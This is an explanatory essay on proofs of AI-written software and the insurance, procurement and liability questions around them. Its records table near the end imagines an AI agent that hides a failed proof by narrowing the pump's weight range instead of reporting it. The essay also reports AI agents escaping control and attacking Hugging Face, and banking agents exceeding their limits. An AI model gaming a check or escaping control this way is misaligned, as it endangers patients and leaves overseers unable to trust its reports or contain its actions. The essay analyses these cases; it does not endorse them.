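A proof costs about the same however many customers a product has. If proving one library costs $45,000, a vendor with 3,000 customers can recover the cost by charging each $15, while a vendor with three customers must charge each $15,000. Requiring proofs would therefore give large vendors an advantage, and some small ones would stop bidding. To reduce a similar burden on small businesses, the Pentagon suspended its requirement for outside cybersecurity assessments of contractors in July 2026, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Issue 292* (2026). Governments could reduce this advantage by paying for proofs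 of widely used open-source libraries and publishing them.

A tender should state the property to be proved and accept any checker that meets published criteria. Naming one proof tool, such as Lean, could tie the government to a single supplier, and the rule might age as badly as the Pentagon's mandate for the programming language Ada. From 1991 a law required Ada for new defense software wherever it was cost-effective, but many programs got exemptions, commercial programmers mostly chose other languages, and the Pentagon dropped the mandate in 1997.

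The government also needs the right to give the specification and proof files to a competitor, or only the original supplier will be able to maintain them. Defense Daily reports that a Senate committee has proposed making such rights the default for software and documentation that contractors deliver with noncommercial products. AI may also weaken this lock-in, since models have already translated most of a textbook's theorems from one proof assistant, Rocq, to another, Lean.

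The most serious danger is that sellers would write weak specifications, as they also might under a safe harbor. An agency that could not tell a weak specification from a strong one would pay for the proofs and get roughly the same software. A general mandate would therefore be premature while so few procurement officials can judge a theorem.

A rule limited to code that reads data from strangers, such as the part of a firewall that parses network messages, could work now. An agency could write one specification for such code and publish it in draft so that competing vendors could point out gaps. It could accept a memory-safe language in place of a proof where the only risk is a memory error, and require a proof where the program must also keep running. At first, bidders without a proof could still compete, but with a lower score, so the agency could see how many suppliers can meet the requirement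 before it excludes any.

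## How would insurers treat proved and unproved software?

A supplier's promise to pay $2 million if its proved software fails is worth little unless the supplier or its insurer has the money. Insurers have a reason to care about proofs because they pay for the failures that proofs prevent. So far, though, many are preparing to exclude AI-written software from their policies, whether or not anyone has proved it correct.

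### Which policy pays

Which policy covers a software failure depends mostly on the kind of harm.

| Policy | What it usually covers | For the infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| General liability, including product liability | Injury to other people and damage to their physical property | The patient's injury |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses when a product or service fails | The hospital's claim for cancelled treatments |
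| Cyber | The costs of an attack, including lost income and claims over leaked data | A break-in through the pump's network code |
| Directors and officers | Claims against a company's managers | Shareholders sue because the managers overstated what the pump maker had proved |

General liability policies usually exclude lost data and purely financial losses, while technology and cyber policies usually exclude injuries. Some losses may fall under either of two policies. For example, if an AI-driven logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain, cyber or property insurance may cover the lost income, according to Jones Day's *aeye on coverage maximizing insurance for ai risks amid emerging exclusions* (2026). The injured patient can depend only on the pump maker's general liability policy, which the new standard AI exclusions target.

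### The exclusions of 2026

Until this year, most policies did not mention AI and so covered it by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this with twenty years ago, when insurers were paying for hacking losses under policies they had not priced to cover them. They excluded hacking and then sold separate cyber policies.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional AI exclusions that ISO made available in January. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. Another removes cover only for advertising claims. The third removes cover for injury and damage caused by a firm's products and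 finished work, which is the cover a pump maker needs most. The forms define generative AI as a system that can create content, such as code.

If an AI model wrote the pump's list function, an insurer using the broadest form could refuse to pay for the patient's injury. A proof would not help, because the exclusion depends on whether AI contributed to the injury, however carefully the maker checked the code. A competitor whose programmers wrote the same function by hand and barely tested it would still be covered.

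Coverage is less clear if a person wrote the code and AI wrote only the proof. The proof is not part of the pump, but the insurer could argue that the maker shipped a bug because it relied on the proof. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, though they also tend to resolve ambiguous exclusions in the customer's favor. As of July, there was no leading case on AI exclusions, according to a lawyer Insurance Journal interviewed.

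W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). A review of state filings found 4,078 AI exclusion records by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The records are of forms, so they don't show how many policies contain an exclusion. An insurer may file a form just to have the option, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

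Sources differ on what share of the filings state regulators approved. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that they approved more than 80%. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), from the insurance agents' association Big "I", gives an approval rate of just over 41% and a refusal rate under 1%. Both could be right if regulators had not yet decided on many of the filings in the second sample. Regulators' reasons for refusing filings included overly broad wording and missing definitions of AI.

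Berkley's exclusion for errors-and-omissions and directors' policies goes further than ISO's. According to CSIS, it bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so even a plaintiff's mistaken allegation might remove cover. Analysts quoted by Big "I" predict that insurers will eventually make exceptions for AI use that customers disclose and that can be audited. AI-written code with a machine-checked proof would be a good candidate, since an insurer could rerun the checker.

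### Policies that cover AI failures

A few specialist insurers already explicitly cover AI failures. CSIS reports that Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer for AI errors and underperformance, and that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June. These limits are small compared with the lawsuits that large AI companies face. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

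Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, is the closest existing product to insurance for a proof. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the AI system misses it. A theorem could replace the target, and the insurer would then bear the risks that the pump's supplier accepted in its warranty.

### What earns a lower premium now

No insurer is widely known to offer a discount for machine-checked proofs. Insurers rarely publish how they set prices for individual customers, so private discounts may exist.

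Cyber insurers typically ask about ordinary security controls, such as whether staff need a second proof of identity to log in, whether the firm keeps backups offline and tests them, whether it monitors its computers for intruders, and how quickly it installs security fixes. A firm with poor answers may pay more or fail to get cover. Insurers often rely on the answers and investigate only after a loss. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy because the customer had misdescribed its login checks, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. A firm could lose its cover in the same way by falsely claiming that software was "formally verified".

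Quick patching may soon deserve less credit from insurers. An analysis cited by CSIS found that the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. A hospital cannot test and install a fix in ten hours. The protection from a proof made before release doesn't depend on how fast customers patch, so proofs should become more valuable to insurers as this interval shrinks.

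Proved software might earn its users a discount even if insurers never examine the proofs. Some cyber insurers scan their customers' networks and compare claims by product. Coalition, for example, reported that customers with a certain Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. If a proved firewall led to fewer claims, its users would eventually get cheaper cover, but insurers would need years of data and would base the discount on the product's claims record rather than its proof.

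### A thousand firms and one shared flaw

An insurance premium covers expected losses, expenses and the cost of capital. Capital is the money an insurer holds to survive a bad year, and shareholders expect a return for putting it at risk.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of a software failure. The expected loss is $10,000 per firm, or $10 million in total. About ten firms have a loss in an average year, but in the worst year out of 200 the number would be about 19. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year that bad. Premiums already provide $10 million for losses, so shareholders must supply another $9 million. If they want an 8% annual return, that costs $720 per firm. Adding $4,500 for staff, commissions and claims handling brings the premium to $15,220.

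Now suppose every firm proves its software, and each firm's own chance of a loss falls to 0.4%. All the proofs rely on the same checker and the same model of the processor, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that a flaw in either causes a loss at every firm. The expected loss per firm is $4,000 from ordinary failures and $1,000 from the shared flaw, half what it was before. But once in a thousand years, on average, the insurer owes $1 billion.

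The premium then depends on how the insurer prepares for that year.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Reinsurance | Capital | Expenses | Premium per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proofs | $10,000 | none | $720 | $4,500 | $15,220 |
| Proofs, with no provision for the shared flaw | $5,000 | none | $400 | $4,500 | $9,900 |
| Proofs, with the shared flaw reinsured | $4,000 | $4,000 | $480 | $4,500 | $12,980 |
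| Proofs, with capital held for the shared flaw | $5,000 | none | $79,600 | $4,500 | $89,100 |

Making no provision for the shared failure looks cheapest, and a test based on the worst year in 200 would miss it because it is rarer than that. Under that test, the insurer needs less capital than before, although one event could bankrupt it. Swiss rules instead use the average of the worst 1% of years. By that measure, the losses the insurer must be able to survive rise from about $19 million to $109 million.

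It would cost the insurer far more to hold the capital itself than the proofs save. Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, is more practical because a reinsurer can spread the risk across hurricanes, earthquakes and other events unrelated to software. The table assumes that the reinsurer charges four times its expected loss, since cover for rare and very large events is expensive. The proofs halve the expected loss, but the premium falls by only 15%.

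Covering more firms makes ordinary losses more predictable, but it only increases the loss from the shared failure. With 100,000 firms, that loss would be $100 billion, roughly what Hurricane Katrina cost insurers in today's money. Private insurers might not cover that much, and CSIS proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modeled partly on the one for terrorism.

The example makes proofs look worse than they are, for two reasons. First, a flaw in a checker does harm only if it concealed a bug in some program. If the flaw affected only one firm in ten, the worst year would cost about $100 million. Second, unproved software has shared failures too. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers at many companies at once, although CSIS argues that a cyber breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. If the unproved firms also had a 0.2%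 chance of a shared failure and proofs lowered it to 0.1%, proofs would reduce both the average loss and the chance of a catastrophe.

An insurer could reduce the danger further by limiting how many of its customers rely on the same processor model, or by charging less if a second, independent checker has accepted the proof.

AI reviewers may be a worse source of shared failures than proof checkers. Bauer (2026) argues in *Three Ceilings* that a reviewer built on the same model as the author tends to miss the same errors, so customers may be unable to show that the work was faulty. Bauer exempts formal proof, where the check is deterministic, but the argument still applies if one AI model writes the specifications for thousands of products and misunderstands the same requirement each time.

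### Why firms buy too little verification

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which AI does most of the work and the capacity to check it is scarce. In this model, firms check too little when they bear only part of the harm from their mistakes.

Let v be the amount of verification, C(v) its cost, and H(v) the harm that remains. In the paper, the harm is the amount of work AI does, multiplied by the share nobody has reliably verified and by a measure of how far the AI departs from what people want. Society is best off when C(v) + H(v) is smallest. At that point, one more unit of verification costs as much as the harm it prevents, so C′(v) = −H′(v).

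A firm that bears only a fraction s of the harm minimizes C(v) + sH(v) instead, so it stops verifying where C′(v) = −sH′(v). Because each unit of verification costs more than the one before, the firm verifies less than it would if it bore all the harm, and it verifies nothing if s is zero.

For example, suppose each component a firm proves prevents $30,000 of harm. The easiest costs $3,000 to prove, the next $6,000, and so on up to $30,000 for the tenth. Society would want all ten proved. A firm that bears a fifth of the harm gains only $6,000 from each proof, so it proves two. The other eight proofs would have cost $156,000 and prevented $240,000 of harm.

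If AI cuts all these costs by 90%, the firm will prove up to 20 components and society would want it to prove up to 100, so the firm still proves only a fifth of what it should. But if the product has only 15 components, the firm will prove them all. Cheap proofs can therefore solve the problem without any change in the law when there is a limited amount to prove. They solve it less well for specifications, which people still have to review.

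The fraction s is small when the law rarely makes firms pay for harm, or when the harm is spread thinly over many people. Verification also has benefits that its buyer doesn't capture, because other firms can use the tools and knowledge it produces. Catalini and colleagues want governments to raise s through strict liability, mandatory insurance and audit requirements.

Catalini and colleagues predict that when every software company can buy the same AI, companies will compete by promising to pay if their code is wrong, a business they call "liability-as-a-service". A company needs capital to make this promise believable, and it needs good records of past work and failures to keep its checking costs down. A supplier of pump software might charge $50,000 for code that comes with a $2 million guarantee, and a rival with identical code but no capital could not match the offer. They expect a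 few large firms to dominate this business. Their prediction rests on a model, not on evidence from such a market.

### Do insurers make their customers careful?

Insurance can make s smaller. Suppose half the insured firms have proofs and an expected loss of $5,000, and the other half have no proofs and an expected loss of $10,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone $7,500 before expenses. A firm that spent $3,000 a year on proofs would save nothing on its premium, and the insurer would cover its losses with or without them, so the firm has little reason to buy proofs.

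*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models an insurer that audits each customer with some probability and otherwise charges the average premium. The model concerns professionals who catch AI's mistakes, but it applies equally well to software proofs. If the insurer checks 80% of firms, a firm with proofs can expect to pay $5,500 for insurance and one without them $9,500. The $4,000 difference is more than the $3,000 cost of the proofs, so firms buy them. The insurer could audit cheaply by rerunning a proof checker.

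The record of cyber insurance gives reason to doubt that insurers would do this. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, summarized by CSIS, that cyber insurers largely failed to improve their customers' security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked little of customers, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

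CSIS blames much of this on insurers' inability to see inside customers' systems. It contrasts cyber insurers with fire insurers, whose underwriters founded the association that still writes American fire codes, and with car insurers, who paid for crash tests. Cyber insurers became stricter after ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020. Many began to require multifactor authentication, which was easy to check and had become expensive to ignore.

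Proofs would let insurers check some properties of their customers' software, but insurers would still have to compete on price. An insurer that pays an expert to read specifications has higher expenses than one that doesn't, and a customer it has approved can take the same proof to a rival. Insurers would be more likely to give credit for standard theorems, such as a theorem that a common library never crashes, because one expert's review could serve thousands of policies.

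### What happened with smart contracts

Smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, are the nearest thing to a test of how insurers would treat proved and unproved software. Their code and losses are usually public, some have machine-checked proofs, and investors can buy cover against their failure.

Proved smart contracts have been involved in large losses. MakerDAO, a lending system, had proofs for its core contracts. When the price of the cryptocurrency ether crashed on 12 March 2020, the network became so congested that few people could bid in MakerDAO's auctions of borrowers' collateral. Some bidders won about $8 million of it for almost nothing. The contracts had worked as specified, but the specification did not account for auctions with only one bidder.

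Euler, another lending system, lost about $197 million in March 2023. The verification firm Certora had worked on its code, but the attacker used a function that Euler added later, which let users give away collateral without checking that their accounts could still cover their debts. The attacker eventually returned most of the money. In November 2025 attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, an exchange, by exploiting rounding errors over many tiny trades. Certora had verified parts of Balancer's system but had not proved that these errors could never add up to a profit.

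A shared flaw has also hit several contracts at once. In July 2023, attackers took roughly $70 million from trading pools built with certain versions of the Vyper compiler. The source code contained a lock against a well-known attack, but a compiler bug made the lock ineffective. A proof about the source code would still have been valid, but it would not have prevented the theft.

These cases don't show how much proofs reduce losses. Projects that pay for verification often hold a lot of money, which attracts attackers, and nobody knows how much they would have lost without verification. None of the losses is known to have come from a faulty proof checker.

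Proofs had little direct effect on the price of cover. In its early years, Nexus Mutual, the best-known seller of such cover, used a formula based on how many tokens its members had staked on a contract's safety, which they could lose if a claim succeeded. Cover cost 2.6% of the insured sum a year with 50,000 tokens or more staked, and about 12% with half as many. The formula did not include audits or proofs, so a proof could lower the price only if it led members to stake more, and never below 2.6%. Nexus Mutual later let managers of separate pools set prices, which gave them more freedom to charge less for proved contracts.

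Sherlock came closer to liability-as-a-service, because it both reviewed code and sold cover against the bugs it missed. It had reviewed Euler's faulty function, and after the attack it accepted a $4.5 million claim. Sherlock had good reason to review the code carefully, but its guarantee covered only about 2% of Euler's losses.

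## Who answers when AI-written code fails, with or without a proof?

An insurer that pays for a software failure can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever else was at fault. The dispute over who made the mistake may therefore continue long after the victim has been paid. Three hypothetical failures show how many people could be blamed.

A travel agency uses code that an AI model wrote and nobody proved correct. A memory bug lets an attacker read the names and passport numbers of 100,000 customers in California.

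A pump maker sells an infusion pump whose dose calculation has been proved to meet its specification. The specification covers patients who weigh between 2 and 200 kg, and for any other weight the code assumes 70 kg. A doctor prescribes 5 units per kilogram per hour for a premature baby who weighs 0.9 kg. The pump delivers 350 units an hour instead of 4.5.

A storage firm advertises its program as "formally verified", relying on a certificate from an outside proof company. The proof is vacuous because the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. A bug destroys an accountancy practice's files, which cost $400,000 to reconstruct.

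### The firm that ships the code

Victims will nearly always first pursue the firm whose name is on the software. California's privacy law lets the travel agency's customers claim between about $100 and $800 each without showing financial loss, if the data was unencrypted and the leak resulted from a failure to maintain reasonable security. Claims from 100,000 customers would total at least $10 million. The pump maker faces a product liability claim, and the storage firm has to answer for an explicit promise.

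The storage firm's advertising is also a problem. The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, and a certificate that nobody at the firm examined may not be enough. In 2017 the FTC sued D-Link, which had advertised its routers as having "advanced network security". D-Link agreed in 2019 to run a software security program with outside assessments. A competitor whose storage program really was proved could also sue for the sales it lost.

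None of the three firms would gain much by blaming the AI. Choi thinks that even an AI developer would have a weak argument if it claimed that its system acted independently, because the developer released an unpredictable system without proper controls. A firm that ships AI-written code has an even weaker argument, since it could have tested the code or proved it correct first.

### The engineer who approved it

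An employer is liable for what its employees do negligently at work, and it usually has more money than they do, so victims rarely sue an individual engineer. California also makes employers reimburse staff for losses that result directly from doing their jobs.

Engineers can, however, be held personally responsible for deliberate wrongdoing. In 2017 an American judge sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, to 40 months in prison for his part in software that cheated emissions tests. An engineer at the storage firm who knew that the theorem was empty and still approved the advertisement could be personally liable for fraud.

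Freelancers are more exposed to liability than employees. Choi warns that AI companies might classify many workers as independent contractors to avoid responsibility for them. A software firm could do the same with the people who approve AI-written code, so that a contractor would have to answer for a review the firm wanted finished in six minutes.

### The model provider and its terms

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms in 2025 required customers to judge whether an output suited their purpose and whether a person should review it. Both companies provided outputs "as is" and generally limited their liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. GitHub's terms for Copilot, its coding assistant, left customers responsible for any suggestion they put into their code. All three companies offered business customers some protection against copyright claims over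 outputs, but they made no similar promise about bugs.

Suppose the travel agency has 20 programmers and pays $100 a month for each. It could recover at most $24,000 from the model provider, or 0.24% of a $10 million loss. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but most small firms have to accept the standard ones.

The cap does not bind the travel agency's customers, who never agreed to it. They could sue the provider for negligence, but no well-known court decision has held a provider liable for an ordinary bug in code that its model wrote for somebody else. The provider would argue that the agency's review came between the model's output and the harm, and some courts might find that the provider owed no duty to people so far removed from it. If the travel agency's customers won, the agency might have to reimburse the provider, because OpenAI's business terms required its customers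 to cover claims over applications they built with its service.

In the EU, a court might treat AI-written code as a component of the pump and the model provider as the component's manufacturer, though no court has decided this yet. Under that reading, the baby's family could sue the provider without proving carelessness.

### People who vouch for someone else's work

The proof company did not write the storage program, but the accountants may have bought it because of the certificate. American courts have dealt for a century with whether certifiers are liable to people who relied on their work, mostly in suits against accountants over their audits.

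In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans hired public weighers to certify the weight of a shipment and give a copy of the certificate to the buyer. The weighers overstated the weight, and the buyer overpaid. Judge Cardozo, of New York's highest court, held the weighers liable to the buyer because the buyer's use of the certificate was the purpose of the job.

Nine years later Cardozo reached a different result in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accountants Touche, Niven had certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer, and supplied 32 signed copies. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but the company was insolvent and had invented more than $700,000 in debts owed to it. Ultramares relied on the certificate to lend Stern money, which it lost. Cardozo held that the accountants were not liable to Ultramares for negligence, because such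 liability would extend "for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

The accountants still faced a fraud claim. Cardozo sent it back for a new trial because people who certify something as true to their own knowledge, when they have no such knowledge, may be committing fraud even if they believe it is true.

Many states now use a rule between these two cases, called negligent misrepresentation. Someone whose business is to supply information is liable for financial losses if they were careless and the victim justifiably relied on the information. The victim must belong to a limited group that the supplier meant to inform, or knew that its client would inform. New York is stricter and requires something close to a contract between the supplier and the victim.

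If the storage firm ordered the certificate specifically to show to the accountants, the proof company is in the same position as the weighers and is probably liable. If the firm put the certificate on its website for anyone to read, the proof company looks more like Touche, and in New York the accountants would probably lose. Their best claim would then be fraud, which might succeed if the certificate said the proof company's engineers had reviewed the specification when nobody had.

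Cheap proofs make Cardozo's worry more realistic, because a company with two employees and an AI model could issue thousands of certificates a year. They also weaken the victim's claim to have relied on the certificate. An expert buyer who had the proof files could have rerun the checker and tested whether the theorem also held for faulty code. An accountancy practice could hardly have done so, and a court would probably view its claim more favourably.

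Claims for physical injury are easier to make. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped on her kitchen floor in new shoes that *Good Housekeeping* had endorsed with its seal. A California appeal court allowed her to sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation. A proof company that lets a pump maker print a "formally verified" seal on its pumps could face a similar claim from an injured patient who relied on the seal.

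### The certifier

Europe's longest fight over a certifier's liability concerns breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, as EU law required before PIP could sell the implants. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, so thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland.

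One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 in the German courts, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 without inspecting its business records or ordering tests of the implants. The court held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine a manufacturer's records. But once it has evidence that a product may not comply, it must take all the steps needed to find out. National law determines whether a certifier that fails in this duty must compensate patients.

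Schmitt lost in Germany. But in 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in another PIP case that certifiers can be liable to patients if they breach their duties. A Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

By this reasoning, a body that certifies proved software would have to act on warnings but would not have to search every theorem for contradictions. One such warning would be a log from the proof company showing that the theorem also held for a version of the program with a known bug. TÜV's duties came from a law that required its approval, whereas a voluntary certifier's duties would have to rest on ordinary negligence or contract.

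Government certifiers have much stronger protection from lawsuits in the United States. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue over the FAA's decision to check aircraft designs only by sampling, because that was a policy choice. The protection does not apply when an agency ignores a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that a federal agency had allegedly licensed without getting the required test data.

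### Specification authors, checker maintainers and customers

An employee usually writes the specification, so the employer answers for mistakes in it. An outside consultant who chose the 2 kg limit would owe the pump maker reasonable care under their contract, and the baby's family might also sue the consultant for negligence. A trade body that publishes a standard specification could be liable too. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court held that the association owed a duty to a patient who caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984, because blood banks followed its safety standards. Courts elsewhere have often refused to hold standards bodies liable.

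Volunteers who maintain a proof checker are the least likely to pay damages. Lean's and Rocq's open-source licences disclaim warranties and liability. An injured patient has not accepted the licence, but would have to show that the volunteers owed them a duty and that a bug in the checker caused the harm. A 1997 federal law protects people who volunteer for non-profit organisations from claims of ordinary negligence. It does not protect the organisations, and a non-profit with paid staff leads Lean's development.

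Customers can also be at fault. If the pump's manual set a 2 kg limit and the hospital ignored it, an American jury could assign the hospital part of the blame. If the accountants kept no backups, they might recover less in damages.

The table applies existing law to the three failures. No court is known to have decided a case like any of them.

| Party | Travel agency: no proof | Pump: the specification omits small babies | Storage program: vacuous proof |
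|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that shipped the code | Probably liable to its customers | Probably liable to the baby | Probably liable for its promise |
| Engineer who approved it | Employer pays | Employer pays | Employer pays, unless the engineer knew the claim was false |
| Model provider | Owes the agency up to the cap; its duty to the agency's customers is untested | The same, with the maker's approval as a further defense | The same |
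| Proof company | Not involved | Probably not liable if it only proved the theorem it was given | Liable to the storage firm up to any cap; liability to the buyer depends on whom the certificate was for |
| Specification author | Not involved | An outside consultant may owe the maker compensation | Often the proof company itself |
| Checker's maintainers | Not involved | Not liable, because the checker worked | Not liable, because the checker worked |
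| Certifier | Usually none | An EU body may be liable if it ignored warning signs | The same, if one approved the product |
| Customer | The agency's customers did nothing wrong | The hospital shares the blame if it ignored a stated limit | The buyer may recover less if it kept no backups |

In every column, the firm that ships the code carries most of the risk. It may recover some of the loss from other parties, but their contracts limit how much.

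### Should the provider or the deployer pay?

People who want the deployer to pay point out that the model provider does not know whether code will run in a game or a hospital pump. The deployer chooses where to use the code, how carefully to test it and whether to sell it. Cheap proofs strengthen this argument because they let the deployer check many properties without trusting the provider.

The opposing argument is that the provider can prevent an error everywhere at once by improving the model, and can spread the remaining cost over millions of customers. Many deployers are also too small to pay for the harm they cause.

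Each side seems to be right about some errors. Suppose a model writes a million components a year and puts a certain bug into one in 1,000 of them. If each bug causes $30,000 of harm, the total is $30 million, but the expected harm per component is only $30, so a proof isn't worth $15,000 to the deployer. The provider could spend $2 million on better training, remove half the bugs and prevent $15 million of harm. But if the component goes into a pump, where the same bug would cause $20 million of harm, the expected harm is $20,000 and the pump maker should buy the proof.

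Victims should be able to sue both the deployer and the model provider. If only deployers were liable, the provider would lose nothing directly by leaving the bug in its model, although customers might eventually switch to a better one. If only providers were liable, they might refuse to serve hospitals, and the pump maker would have less reason to buy the proof. A court could assign the provider a larger share of the damages when it knew about a recurring error and did not fix it.

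Whether the provider should face negligence or strict liability is a separate dispute. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because AI models benefit many people who pay the developer nothing. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but earned only part of the benefit might hold back useful models. Choi adds that strict liability works best when the developer knows how to prevent the harm at reasonable cost, and that it only penalises the developer when nobody knows how.

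Some deployers are passing the risk on to their customers, as American banks did in 2026 with AI agents that log in to accounts and move money. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that under Wells Fargo's new terms, from 24 November, a transaction counts as the customer's own if the customer gave the agent login details or permission. This applies even if the agent misunderstood its instructions or exceeded its limits, unless a consumer protection law provides otherwise. Citibank made a similar change.

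JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced in October that the bank would block outside agents from customer accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). A month later, *JPMorgan, Citibank y Bank of America avisan* (Qué!, 2026) listed JPMorgan among five banks changing their terms so that whoever authorises an agent bears the cost of its errors.

These terms cannot override federal law, which limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers. But if a customer gives someone their login details, transfers by that person usually count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that they no longer are. It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under this rule. Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, another of the five banks, wants AI developers to share responsibility for these accidents, which would be in his bank's interest.

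California's suit against OpenAI involves no dispute between provider and deployer, because OpenAI was running its own models when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state sued on 16 November under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman as saying that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

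California does not have to show that OpenAI broke a contract or injured a particular person. It is seeking court orders, the return of profits, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court treated each of about 53 undisclosed incidents as a violation, the penalties would total about $265,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a false claim. If a million people received one, the maximum would be $5 billion. The storage firm could face penalties calculated the same way for its advertisement.

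Congress is considering a more direct rule. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If it passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The rule fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it fits the travel agency's leak less well because the model did what the agency asked and did it badly. A coding agent that installed the faulty code without permission would be a closer case.

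### Does cheap proof move blame to the specification?

Because a valid proof rules out coding errors for the properties it covers, the people who wrote or approved the specification and its assumptions will draw more scrutiny. This changes little for the baby's family, because the pump maker is liable whether its programmer or its specification author made the mistake.

A proof matters much more when the specification came from outside the firm. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), a contractor building a dry dock moved a sewer according to the government's plans. The sewer later burst because the plans were inadequate, and the Supreme Court held that a contractor who follows the owner's specifications is not responsible for defects in them. A software supplier could make the same argument against a customer that wrote the specification, and a proof would be excellent evidence that the supplier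 had followed it.

A proof could even help a supplier against a claim by an injured third party if the customer is the federal government. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after a crash in 1983 because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned of dangers known to it but not to the government.

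A machine-checked proof would meet the conformity requirement better than almost any other evidence. It would not help a contractor that knew about the 2 kg problem and kept quiet. Proving a vacuous theorem probably would not help either, because a specification that any program meets is hardly precise.

Inside a firm, the shift could be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. If an AI model writes the code, the specification and the proof, the engineer who approves them may be the only person named in the file.

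### Records that would show who decided

Suppose the pump maker kept everything, and its records show how the baby's weight fell outside the specification.

| Record | What it contains | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The engineer asks for a specification that covers every patient | The engineer did not ask for a weight limit |
| First specification | It covers every weight above zero | The model had understood the request |
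| Proof log | The proof fails for weights below 2 kg | The attempt had found the dangerous case |
| Specification history | The agent narrows the range to 2–200 kg, and the proof succeeds | The model removed the case instead of reporting it |
| Review log | The engineer approves this and 40 other changes in six minutes | The firm had a chance to notice, but its review was careless |

Without the first four records, the engineer would appear to have chosen the limit. The pump maker could use them to show the model provider exactly what went wrong, although the cap would still restrict the pump maker's claim. The family's lawyers could use the failed proof in the same records against the pump maker.

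Keeping such records takes some planning. The agent needs its own account, or the history will attribute its changes to the engineer. The firm should keep its own copy of the prompts, because a model provider may delete them after a few weeks. It should also store hashes of the files with an outside party, so that nobody can rewrite the history undetected after an accident. American courts can penalise a firm for destroying evidence when it should have expected a lawsuit.

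Banks have a similar gap in their evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (March 2026), the bank's record of an instruction is binding unless it is plainly wrong. A customer whose agent paid the wrong person would therefore need their own record of what they had told the agent. Hong reports that Meta is working with the customer-service company Sierra on Poppy, a standard for how an agent identifies itself and gets its user's permission. Software firms need a similar standard for specifications that names the person or model that wrote each line and the person who accepted it.
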